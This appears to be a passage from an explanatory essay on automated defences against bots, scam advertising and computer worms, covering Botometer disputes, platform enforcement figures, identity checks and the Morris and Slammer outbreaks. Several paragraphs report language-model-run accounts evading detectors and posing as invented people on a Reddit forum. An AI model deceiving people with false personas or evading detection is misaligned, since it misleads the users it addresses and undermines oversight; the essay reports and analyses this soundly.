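The real base rate of bots is disputed. Twitter put bots at less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, while Elon Musk, who was negotiating to buy the company, said there were many more. A widely cited 2017 academic estimate was 9% to 15% of active accounts. In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), an early review, Botometer's makers admitted that nobody knew exactly how many bots there were.

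With 1% bots, most of the detector's alarms would be correct only if it flagged fewer than about 0.9% of people. Making it stricter would achieve this, but it would also catch fewer bots. Adding a second detector could also help. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag 8,100 bots and 2,475 people, so 77% of the accounts flagged twice would be bots. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both detectors will often flag the same unusual accounts. A platform can still investigate flagged accounts, for example by asking their owners to prove who they are, but a researcher who only wants to count bots cannot.

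### The dispute over Botometer

Botometer has been central to this problem because so many people outside the project relied on it. Researchers at Indiana University released it in May 2014, and it had served more than a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues described it in *BotOrNot* (2016). Social scientists used it to estimate how many bots took part in elections and other public debates.

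Its makers had good reasons to think it worked. In their tests, early versions had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen bot had a 90% to 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person. Users kept misreading the score as the probability that an account was a bot, so in version 3 the makers added a figure that adjusts for the proportion of accounts that are bots, assumed to be 15%. In version 4 they replaced the single classifier with one for people and one for each type of bot, and used the result from whichever was clearest. They reasoned that people resemble one another more closely than a fake follower resembles a political bot.

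Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer version 3 on accounts that should have been easy to classify: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, self-declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled. They scored 4,134 accounts, most of them daily for three months, and reweighted the results as if 15% of the accounts were bots. At the strict threshold that Keller and Klinger had chosen for a study of the 2017 German election, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

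The makers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found one possible example, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been active. The makers then added the critics' data to the training examples for version 4, and the critics agreed that the new version performed better overall. They still objected that it was unclear what type of bot Botometer identified and that the tool had too little non-English training data.

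In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) made the much broader criticism that counting bots with such a tool is circular. To choose the best threshold, a researcher has to know roughly how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to find out. A researcher who expects many bots will choose a low threshold and find many. Even Botometer's assumption that 15% of accounts are bots came from an earlier version of Botometer.

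Gallwitz and Kreil also checked flagged accounts by hand. Keller and Klinger had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the exercise in 2019 with the same threshold, the figure was 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They examined 109 of these, chosen at regular intervals from the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only once. They then examined 121 accounts from a list of suspected bots shared by Adam Dunn and colleagues, who had studied vaccine messages. Five were harmless bots, and the other 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation. The people included a paediatrician, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization.

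In April 2018, Botometer also rated 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that its developers had added the politicians to the training data.

This is strong evidence against the published counts, but much weaker evidence that malicious social bots may hardly exist, as Gallwitz and Kreil hint. If none of 109 sampled accounts is a bot, the true share could still be almost 3%, or more than 7,000 of the flagged followers. Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected accounts largely one by one, which is how the volunteers in the 2017 experiment missed three-quarters of the newer bots. A real name and a verifiable career show that the trauma surgeon is a person, but not every account in the samples had them. The accounts that supported the candidate in Rome also seem to be the kind of bot that Gallwitz and Kreil said they had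 yet to see.

By 2023 Botometer's makers partly agreed with their critics. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy falls on accounts unlike the training examples, and recommended that researchers who need high accuracy label accounts from their own setting and train a new classifier. They also warned against fixed thresholds and suggested comparing the distribution of scores between two groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already rejected that suggestion, because groups with the same proportion of bots can have different distributions. The argument was still going on in July 2025, when Cresci, Yang and colleagues last revised *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), a reply to critics that the Italian and Indiana groups wrote together.

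Yang and Menczer (2022), two of the makers, also argued that an exact count of fake accounts would do little to solve the problems people blame on these accounts. They found that verified, high-profile accounts had openly spread misinformation about Covid-19. Their point about misinformation is fair, but it does not help a defender decide which accounts to remove.

### Tests that a single question can pass

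Detectors score well in published tests partly because of how researchers put the tests together. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tried very simple rules on the standard collections of labelled accounts. On the data from the 2017 experiment, a rule that checked only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was right 98% of the time, almost as often as the best neural network.

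The genuine accounts in this collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had mentioned an earthquake, asking about their situation. Those who answered were clearly human, so the researchers kept them as examples of real users. A program trained on these data can therefore score very well by learning to recognise talk of earthquakes. In another collection, checking whether Twitter had verified an account was enough to get 82% accuracy, because the researchers who built it had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

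Hays and colleagues tested whether what a program learned from some collections would apply to others, by training it on all but one and testing it on the one left out. Most results were little better than guessing. The exceptions were collections that shared accounts with the training data or were produced by similar methods.

This leaves the 2017 findings about Twitter and its users standing, since neither had learned from that collection, but it casts doubt on later detectors that researchers both trained and tested on such data. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of bots during the pandemic, cites an AUC of 0.99 for Botometer version 4 and then counts every account above a fixed threshold as a bot. A near-perfect score on data similar to a detector's training data gives little reason to trust that count.

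The doubtful figures are also still being cited. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025), a review of 49 works selected from 534, repeats the finding that the share of bots among German party followers rose to 9.9% in 2017, a result that Gallwitz and Kreil could not reproduce.

### Accounts run by language models

Language models remove some of the clues, such as repetitive wording, used by detectors that examine one account at a time. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that bots driven by these models adapt both their language and their behaviour, which makes leading detectors perform notably worse against them. The paper proposes its own detector, which creates a conflict of interest, but the claim is consistent with what happened when earlier waves of bots arrived. The paper still cites the 2017 estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots.

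Defenders can use language models too. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), detectors that combine a model's reading of the text with images, timing and the network of contacts have raised F1 by up to 9 percentage points on the TwiBot-22 benchmark. That gain is worthwhile, but the benchmark dates from 2022, so most of its bots are older than the current language models. A higher score on it is therefore weak evidence of how many AI-run accounts a platform would catch today.

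People have already failed to notice such accounts in ordinary use. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Over several months, the accounts posted more than a thousand comments written by a language model, sometimes in the voice of an invented person such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, but its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025. The users had no particular reason to be suspicious, so the case does not show how well they would have spotted bots if asked to look. But a defence that relies on users' reports needs users to become suspicious without being asked.

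Group detectors should hold up better, because they depend less on how well any one account writes. Many accounts working for one operator still have to promote the same candidate or product, however convincing each one is. Cresci has suggested that defenders look for deceptive coordination, regardless of who or what is behind it, instead of trying to sort accounts into bots and people. This would also catch paid human trolls and avoid arguments about partly automated accounts. It would help little against a single AI persona persuading one stranger, because there are no other accounts to compare it with.

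## When those able to act are not those harmed: social media companies

Nobody outside Facebook could have built an equivalent of ClueBot NG for it. An outsider who finds a network of bots there can publish a list of the accounts, but only the company can delete them or see the logs that record the device, phone number and internet connection behind each one.

Much of the harm falls on people other than the companies. Thomas, Grier and Paxson's *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* describes an attacker who used 25,860 fraudulent Twitter accounts to disrupt political discussion, which did more damage to the people talking than to Twitter. In a smaller case, a hijacker used a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. The recruiter estimates that Meta, Facebook's owner, received more than 100 reports about the account. Before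 Meta took it down, a former army officer who trusted her had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had lost money.

### Reasons to act, and reasons not to

Bots make a platform less valuable to advertisers, who want to reach real customers, and users may leave a service that keeps exposing them to fraud. When Twitter went public in 2013, it warned investors that spam could put off both groups. Governments can also fine platforms, and victims can sue them.

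Companies probably have less incentive to inflate their audience figures with bots than critics often suspect. Truthdig's *Facebook Says It Axed 3.2 Billion Fake Accounts in Last Six Months* reports that Facebook caught nearly all of the fake accounts it removed in six months of 2019 before they became active, so they had never counted as users. The incentive is harder to dismiss for the accounts that survive, which do count. Meta (2026) estimates that fakes made up 5% of Facebook's daily active people at the end of 2025.

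Stricter enforcement also hurts real users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, which implies that roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. The figure covers enforcement in general, so precision on fake accounts may differ. Still, the risk of wrongly locking people out of their accounts is a legitimate reason for a company to be cautious.

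The largest conflict is over revenue, because fraudsters buy advertising. If removing a group of fraudsters costs a company *c* in lost sales, staff time and mistakes, and saves it *s* in fines and departing customers, the company gains by acting only if *s* is greater than *c*. Society gains whenever *s* + *h* is greater than *c*, where *h* is the harm the fraudsters do to everyone else. Tabarrok's navy doesn't have this problem because it owns the carriers, so *h* is close to zero.

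### What the companies catch

Early evidence from Twitter was encouraging. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Grier, Paxson and Song, 2011) examined 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Twitter stopped 77% of the spam accounts within a day of their first post, and fewer than 9% had formed relationships with ordinary users. But the sample contains only accounts that Twitter caught, so it cannot show how many Twitter missed. Even within the sample, five campaigns totalling 145,000 accounts continued for months.

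Two years later, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, worked with Twitter on the businesses that sold such accounts in bulk. Twitter suspended a large number of them at once, and the team immediately ordered more from the ten sellers with the biggest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts that arrived, 90% were already suspended, Boing Boing (2013) reports. Twitter could clearly do a lot of damage to this trade, but the sellers soon changed their methods and began registering accounts again, so it had to keep up the effort.

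Facebook had an automated defence too, the Facebook Immune System, which checked every action on the site in real time. *The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, describes how researchers at the University of British Columbia tested it in 2011 by running 102 fake accounts for eight weeks. The researchers created the accounts by hand, with attractive profile pictures, and software then ran them. Each bot posted random quotations and sent 25 friend requests a day, a rate chosen to avoid triggering tests for automation. Within six days, 19% of randomly chosen strangers had accepted. The bots then sent requests to friends of those people, and 55% accepted. When a bot and its target had eleven or more friends in common, the acceptance rate was about 80%.

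Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all after users had flagged them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues saw no sign that its software had detected an organised campaign. The bots did little that looked harmful, though, and Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 accounts in a pilot study with cruder bots. The bots were also collecting data, however, and gained access to the birth dates of roughly 535,000 people who had never accepted a bot's friend request but were friends of someone who had.

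Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its software found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. This percentage measures how many of the accounts Meta acted against were found first by its software, not how many of all fake accounts it caught. If a platform has 1,000 fake accounts and removes 500, of which its software found 499 and a user reported one, it can report a rate of 99.8% even though half the fake accounts remain.

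The totals are hard to interpret as well. Facebook acted against 6.5 billion fake accounts in 2019 and 2.62 billion in 2023, according to an analysis by the trade body VAB, reported by PPC Land. The fall could mean that fewer people tried to create fake accounts or that Facebook caught fewer of them. Facebook estimated that about 5% of the accounts remaining on the site were fake, both in 2019 and at the end of 2025. Only Meta has the data to check these estimates, but if they are right, Facebook's defences have kept up with a very large flow of fakes without reducing their share.

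### Buying bots to see what survives

Outsiders can get round this problem by buying fake engagement, because then they know which accounts are fake. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has done this repeatedly since 2019. In an early round, Bay and Fredheim reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms and found that more than 95% were still online three weeks later.

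For the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) published 126 posts on seven platforms in autumn 2025 and bought likes, comments, views, shares and followers from commercial suppliers. About 30,000 accounts delivered roughly 100,000 of these, and the team then counted how many remained.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks |
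|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok. Across the seven platforms, the average share of accounts removed was 50%, up from 13% in 2024. VKontakte, a Russian network, and Bluesky, which was new to the test, account for some of that rise, but the other five averaged about 40%, so the improvement is probably real.

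Removing a bot does not always undo its work. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. Reporting the bots still achieved little. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the team reported, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok cleaned up the posts that the team showed it but not the others.

Prices suggest that beating the platforms' defences doesn't cost sellers much. A fake Instagram account cost less than one euro cent and a fake X account just over one, while €10 bought 156,000 views on X. The test covers only bots that anyone can order online, so a government's more careful accounts might survive longer. Still, Facebook did not remove 61% of these known fakes in the quarter for which Meta reported its 99.9% figure.

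### Scam advertising on Meta

A platform loses nothing directly when it deletes a bot that someone else sold, but it loses a paying customer when it removes a fraudulent advertiser. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects a Reuters series from late 2025 based on internal Meta documents. Meta's staff had projected that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

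People commission these advertisements, but software chooses who sees them, and a user who clicks on one is likely to see more. Horwitz bought an advertisement promising a 10% weekly return to test whether Meta would stop it. Meta's software ran it and offered ten AI-generated variations, including one addressed to readers tired of living from paycheck to paycheck. Meta's advertising system is arguably a harmful automated agent itself, since the definition does not depend on the owner's intentions.

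Meta also has a counter-agent, which estimates the probability that each advertiser is a fraud. The company banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%, and charged other suspects higher prices. Sahami and colleagues' reasoning about junk mail implies that a 95% threshold is right if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. They set their own threshold at 99.9%, so one as high as 95% could be reasonable. But a user who sets a mail filter bears both kinds of error, whereas Meta loses business when it bans an honest advertiser and other people lose their savings when it keeps a fraudulent one.

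Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, Meta's team vetting advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. Its staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. They also calculated that rules making Meta liable for scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, which gives some idea of the harm others were bearing.

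Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective picture. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, that charging suspected scammers more to advertise had reduced both scam reports and revenue slightly, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That total is not comparable with the 15 billion a day, because one advertisement can appear on millions of screens.

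The stronger evidence comes from two occasions when Meta's effort changed. In the first, Meta found that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

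The second was in Taiwan, which ordered platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In terms of the earlier inequality, the government had raised *s* above *c*.

Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam advertisements then fell by 96%. In Meta's own tests in markets with mandatory verification, scam advertisements immediately fell by up to 29%. Meta's figure is the better guide to the effect of verification alone, because the ministry's figure covers only investment scams and a period in which Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanner and a reporting website. Meta's software also redirected many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries, where they did the same harm.

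Meta's staff thought the company could verify all advertisers in any country within six weeks. Meta had required identity checks for political advertising since 2018, and Google had begun checking all its advertisers in 2020. But Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and according to the Pulitzer Prizes' collection, the company decided to do it only where the law required it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the company acts only when forced.

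The pressure has since grown. In March 2026 Meta promised that verified advertisers would provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, according to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams (Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026)). Meta is fighting a separate case brought by the Consumer Federation of America, partly over whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what others post, covers scam advertising (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)). If Meta wins that argument, *s* will fall again, at least in the United States.

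### How outsiders lost their view

Botometer needed Twitter's permission to work, whereas spam filters never needed permission from spammers. In February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced the end of free access to its data. Its new plans charged $100 a month for a small allowance and tens of thousands of dollars a month for the volumes researchers had been using. Botometer could no longer fetch an account's recent posts. Its makers kept a version online, but it could only look up scores based on data from before June 2023, so it can't identify bots created since.

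Other academic detectors were weakened in the same way. A team without new data has to train on old collections of accounts, and it cannot easily check a platform's claims about its own removals. Twitter's change to its data prices was enough to weaken these defences, whether or not the company objected to them.

European law has restored part of this access. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly visible data to study certain risks to the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. But in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Access for approved research projects also does not replace a public website where any journalist could check an account in a few seconds, and the law does not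 let researchers remove the bots they find.

### Making fake accounts harder to run

Musk justified the new charges as a redesign, saying that scammers and manipulators were abusing free automated access and that a fee with an identity check would clean things up. Charging for the official channel does stop cheap bots that rely on it, but it also shuts out researchers, hobbyists and useful bots, which have no other legitimate way in. Dishonest operators can bypass the official channel by imitating a web browser, as the bots in the 2011 Facebook experiment did to send friend requests. In the NATO centre's tests, the share of bought engagement that survived on X fell from 82% in 2022 to 43% in 2025. The charges may have contributed, but so may better detection, and the tests cannot separate the two.

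Charging each user raises the cost of a large botnet much more than that of a single fraud. At $8 a month, roughly what X has charged for a blue tick, 10,000 accounts would cost $80,000 a month, but $8 is a small expense for a fraudster hoping to take C$40,000 from one victim. The tick can even help the fraudster if users still read it as proof of identity. The European Commission fined X partly because anyone could buy a tick without a meaningful identity check. Fees also exclude people who cannot afford them.

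Identity checks should work better, and the Taiwanese results suggest that they do, at least for advertisers. But criminals get round them with forged documents or rented accounts. Horwitz paid $30 or less for each of several accounts belonging to Meta's established Chinese agencies. Checks also carry greater risks for ordinary users, since they can expose a dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner. VKontakte, which requires government-controlled identity checks for advertisers, had the most expensive fake accounts in the NATO centre's test, at about 72 cents, and removed the most. State supervision may explain this, but few people would want other networks to copy it.

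Proof-of-humanity checks aim to stop bots without asking users for their names. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. By 2011, businesses were using cheap human labour to solve CAPTCHAs for $1 per thousand. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues automated account creation on X and Instagram by paying such a service, while TikTok and YouTube did not show their program a CAPTCHA. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the team's automated accounts, so a platform can do better. CAPTCHAs also obstruct people with poor eyesight.

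A stronger version comes from World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device scans a person's irises and issues a credential showing that the holder is a person who has not registered before. This would limit how many accounts one operator could open, but it shuts out anyone who lives far from a scanner or refuses to be scanned. Regulators in Spain and Kenya have at times ordered the company to stop scanning. Holders can also sell or lend their credentials to a bot's operator. There is little evidence yet of how much the scheme would reduce fake accounts on a large network.

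The remaining proposal is for AI agents to identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, an agent signs each request it makes to a website, much as DKIM signs e-mail. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does this. A signature stops a criminal from passing off a bot as OpenAI's, and it lets a website's owner know whom to complain to. The scheme could also exclude small operators that nobody recognises, even if their signatures are valid.

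Honest agents need a reward for identifying themselves, but they may not be getting one. In September 2026, the security expert Schneier published an e-mail from a self-described AI agent that had tried to earn money online (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The agent claimed that websites blocked it just as they blocked bots that hid their identity, mostly through CAPTCHAs and checks on its internet address. Schneier accepted that a person might have written the message, and one agent's account would prove little anyway. But the incentive problem is real, and it resembles the stalemate over e-mail authentication, which Google could end because it could identify bulk senders by their volume. A website, by contrast, can't refuse unsigned agents until it can tell them apart from its human visitors.

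## Speed: worms that spread faster than people could respond

A platform that takes a month to remove a fake account still prevents any harm the account would have done later. A late defence against a program that copies itself may prevent very little, because the program may already have reached nearly every machine it can infect. Antivirus software could keep up while viruses spread on disks that people carried between computers, but worms could spread without anyone carrying them.

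### Signatures, and the gap they leave

A virus is code that inserts copies of itself into other programs, so it spreads when people run or share them. One called Brain appeared on PCs in 1986 and spread on floppy disks, according to Scientific American. The following year a German programmer, Bernd Fix, neutralised a virus called Vienna, which Kaspersky describes as the first time anyone had done so. Ross Greenberg, who wrote an early antivirus program called Flu_Shot, recalls in Network Computing's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front* (2006) that its first release covered all 81 viruses then known. Antivirus software therefore emerged unprompted within a year or two.

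Most of these products came to rely on signatures:

1. Somebody notices a computer misbehaving and sends the infected program to an antivirus company.
2. An analyst looks for a short sequence of code that occurs in the virus but not in ordinary programs. This is the signature. The analyst also works out how to remove the virus without destroying the program it has infected.
3. The company sends the signature to its customers, whose scanners search their files for it.

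*Fighting Computer Viruses*, a 1997 article by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues at IBM, reports that a signature was typically 16 to 30 bytes long, out of several thousand in the whole virus. The best scanners could check 10,000 programs for 10,000 signatures in under ten minutes, and they rarely raised false alarms.

Signature scanners are weak against new viruses because nobody can write a signature until the virus has infected someone. If a victim takes two days to send in a sample, the analysis takes a day and customers update their scanners weekly, some customers will be unprotected for ten days. This delay was tolerable in the 1990s because most customers had the signature long before they encountered the virus. Kephart and colleagues found that a successful virus took months or even years to become established, and that only about 5% of known viruses ever turned up on the several hundred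 thousand PCs that IBM monitored.

Analysts had more trouble with the number of viruses. By 1995, people were writing more than three new viruses a day, and human analysts were "just barely able to keep pace", according to *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1995). In the early 1990s, some virus writers had also produced viruses that changed their code with each copy, so no simple signature fitted. Greenberg says this gave them an advantage for a few weeks, until rival antivirus researchers pooled their work.

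IBM therefore built a prototype that did the analysts' job automatically. A PC that detected suspicious behaviour sent a copy of the suspect program to a central computer, which got the virus to infect decoy programs. The computer then extracted a signature and returned a cure, usually in less than five minutes. The prototype also passed the cure to neighbouring machines. This made the response much faster, but one machine still had to encounter the virus before the others could be protected.

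### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen, who introduced "virus" as a technical term, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. His proof, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), works by contradiction. Suppose a detector, D, can examine any program and always report correctly whether it is a virus. A virus writer can then write a program, C, that contains D and begins by running D on C itself.

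- If D reports that C is a virus, C infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
- If D reports that C is not a virus, C infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

D therefore gives a wrong answer about C whichever answer it gives, so a detector that is always right cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a detector that catches every virus with no false positives, but a detector can still achieve either one alone. A detector that condemned every program would catch every virus, and one that is allowed to miss some viruses can avoid false positives entirely. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, there is a detector that catches it, and for any particular detector, there is a virus that evades it. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that defenders should look for methods that work well in practice.

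In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) could prove only isolation safe, and few people would accept a policy under which users share neither programs nor data. Even a perfect virus detector would not have been enough to identify harmful programs, because a virus need not do harm. Cohen gives the example of a virus that asks permission and then compresses the programs it infects to save disk space.

In practice, the time it took to get a sample and distribute a signature was a bigger problem for defenders than Cohen's contradictory program. Worms made that delay much more serious.

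### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a Cornell student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm on the internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. The worm broke into machines running certain versions of the Unix operating system by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common programs. One of these programs set aside 512 bytes of memory for incoming text but did not check the text's length. The worm sent it 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote part of the program's memory so that the machine ran instructions hidden in the text.

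The worm destroyed no files, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too busy to do anything else. Each copy was supposed to check whether another was already running, but one in seven skipped the check. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, an account of the outbreak, the computer scientist Spafford (1991) blames the overloading mainly on these skipped checks.

Programmers at Berkeley noticed the worm soon after 10 p.m., about five hours after its release, and e-mailed a partial fix just before 6 a.m. But people were sending warnings over the same network that the worm was clogging. At Purdue University, Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he could not read the warning from Berkeley. He assumed that a familiar hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart. The warning he sent at 8.18 a.m. did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Many sites had disconnected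 themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the fixes.

Most sites had removed the worm within two days. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, credits university experts with most of the work and the government with little. The defence emerged unprompted, but only after the worm had infected thousands of machines. The usual figure of 6,000 is unreliable. Somebody apparently took an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and applied that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

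GAO found that users had not known whom to tell about the worm or whose fixes to trust. In mid-November, DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to give them a central point of contact. CERT was a sponsored defence staffed by people. They could pass on a reliable fix much sooner than the improvised network of 1988, but they still needed hours to produce one.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, left people only minutes to respond. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier, but many administrators had not installed it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak from recordings of the worm's traffic to several networks, including one that was otherwise unused. In the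 first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines it could reach. The team counted 74,856 infected addresses and believed the true number was higher.

Code Red, a worm that infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001, took 37 minutes to double its number of infections. Code Red and Slammer both tried internet addresses at random, but Code Red had to open a connection to each one and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet of data, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Early in the Slammer outbreak, the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

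Slammer's traffic overwhelmed networks, even though the worm carried no instructions to do damage. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals.

The speed follows from simple arithmetic. If one infected machine becomes two after 8.5 seconds, the number infected after *t* seconds is

*N* = 2^(*t* ÷ 8.5)

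| Time since release | Doublings | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 34 seconds | 4 | 16 |
| 68 seconds | 8 | 256 |
| 102 seconds | 12 | 4,096 |
| 136 seconds | 16 | 65,536 |

In this model, Slammer reaches 75,000 machines after 16.2 doublings, or about 2 minutes 18 seconds. For the first minute, so few machines are infected that an administrator would probably notice nothing.

Real worms slow down, partly because they run out of victims. When half the vulnerable machines are already infected, half the packets that reach a vulnerable machine are wasted. The standard model of an epidemic allows for this. If *i* is the infected share of vulnerable machines, it grows at the rate

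*βi*(1 − *i*), where *β* = *rV* ÷ 2³²

Here *r* is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, *V* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. If *r* is 4,000 and *V* is 75,000, *β* is about 0.07 per second. That gives an initial doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds.

In this model, with the measured figure, Slammer infects 90% of its victims in about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The real worm took longer because its own traffic slowed its spread. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million packets a second, and parts of the internet had no capacity left for more.

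People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the network port that Slammer used, which was easy because little else depended on it. This relieved the congestion but hardly limited the infection, since nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. If Slammer had used the port for web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm.

Three of the researchers had argued the year before, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), that such worms were possible. Defenders had this warning and the patch, but nothing that could act within two minutes.

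### How fast automatic containment would have to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated what an automatic defence would have needed to do to contain a worm. They began with a worm like Code Red, which could infect 360,000 machines and tried ten addresses a second from each infected machine. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept the worm to 1% of those 360,000 machines for 24 hours in at least 95 of 100 runs.

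A defence that blocked the addresses of infected machines had to react within 20 minutes, even if every machine on the internet took part. In the epidemic model, an infected machine probed 10 of the internet's 2³² addresses per second, and 360,000 machines were vulnerable. It therefore needed 2³² ÷ (10 × 360,000), or about 1,190 seconds, to find a new victim. If the defence blocks each infected machine before then, that machine infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out.

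Filtering the worm by its content gave defenders two hours to respond, because one signature blocks every copy. A worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second left them only two minutes. Slammer would have left about as little time, since by the doubling model's estimate it reached a tenth of its victims in 110 seconds. IBM's prototype took just under five minutes to respond, which would have been too slow, and it needed a working network to send samples and cures.

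Later simulations assumed that only some networks took part. When filters took two hours to react, placing them at the edge of three-quarters of customer networks still let the original, slow worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Placing them at the 40 best-connected internet providers instead kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic passes through those providers. But against a worm ten times as fast, filters at even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18%, no matter how quickly they reacted. Those providers covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm spread through the rest.

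These results come from a model, and a worm that tried addresses in a cleverer order would have been harder to stop. The results are also optimistic because the defenders in the model recognise the worm and share its signature without mistakes. Dozens of competing companies would have had to install compatible filters and let software operate them without human approval. Moore and colleagues concluded that this would need extensive cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such defences emerge without planning.

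### Closing the door in advance

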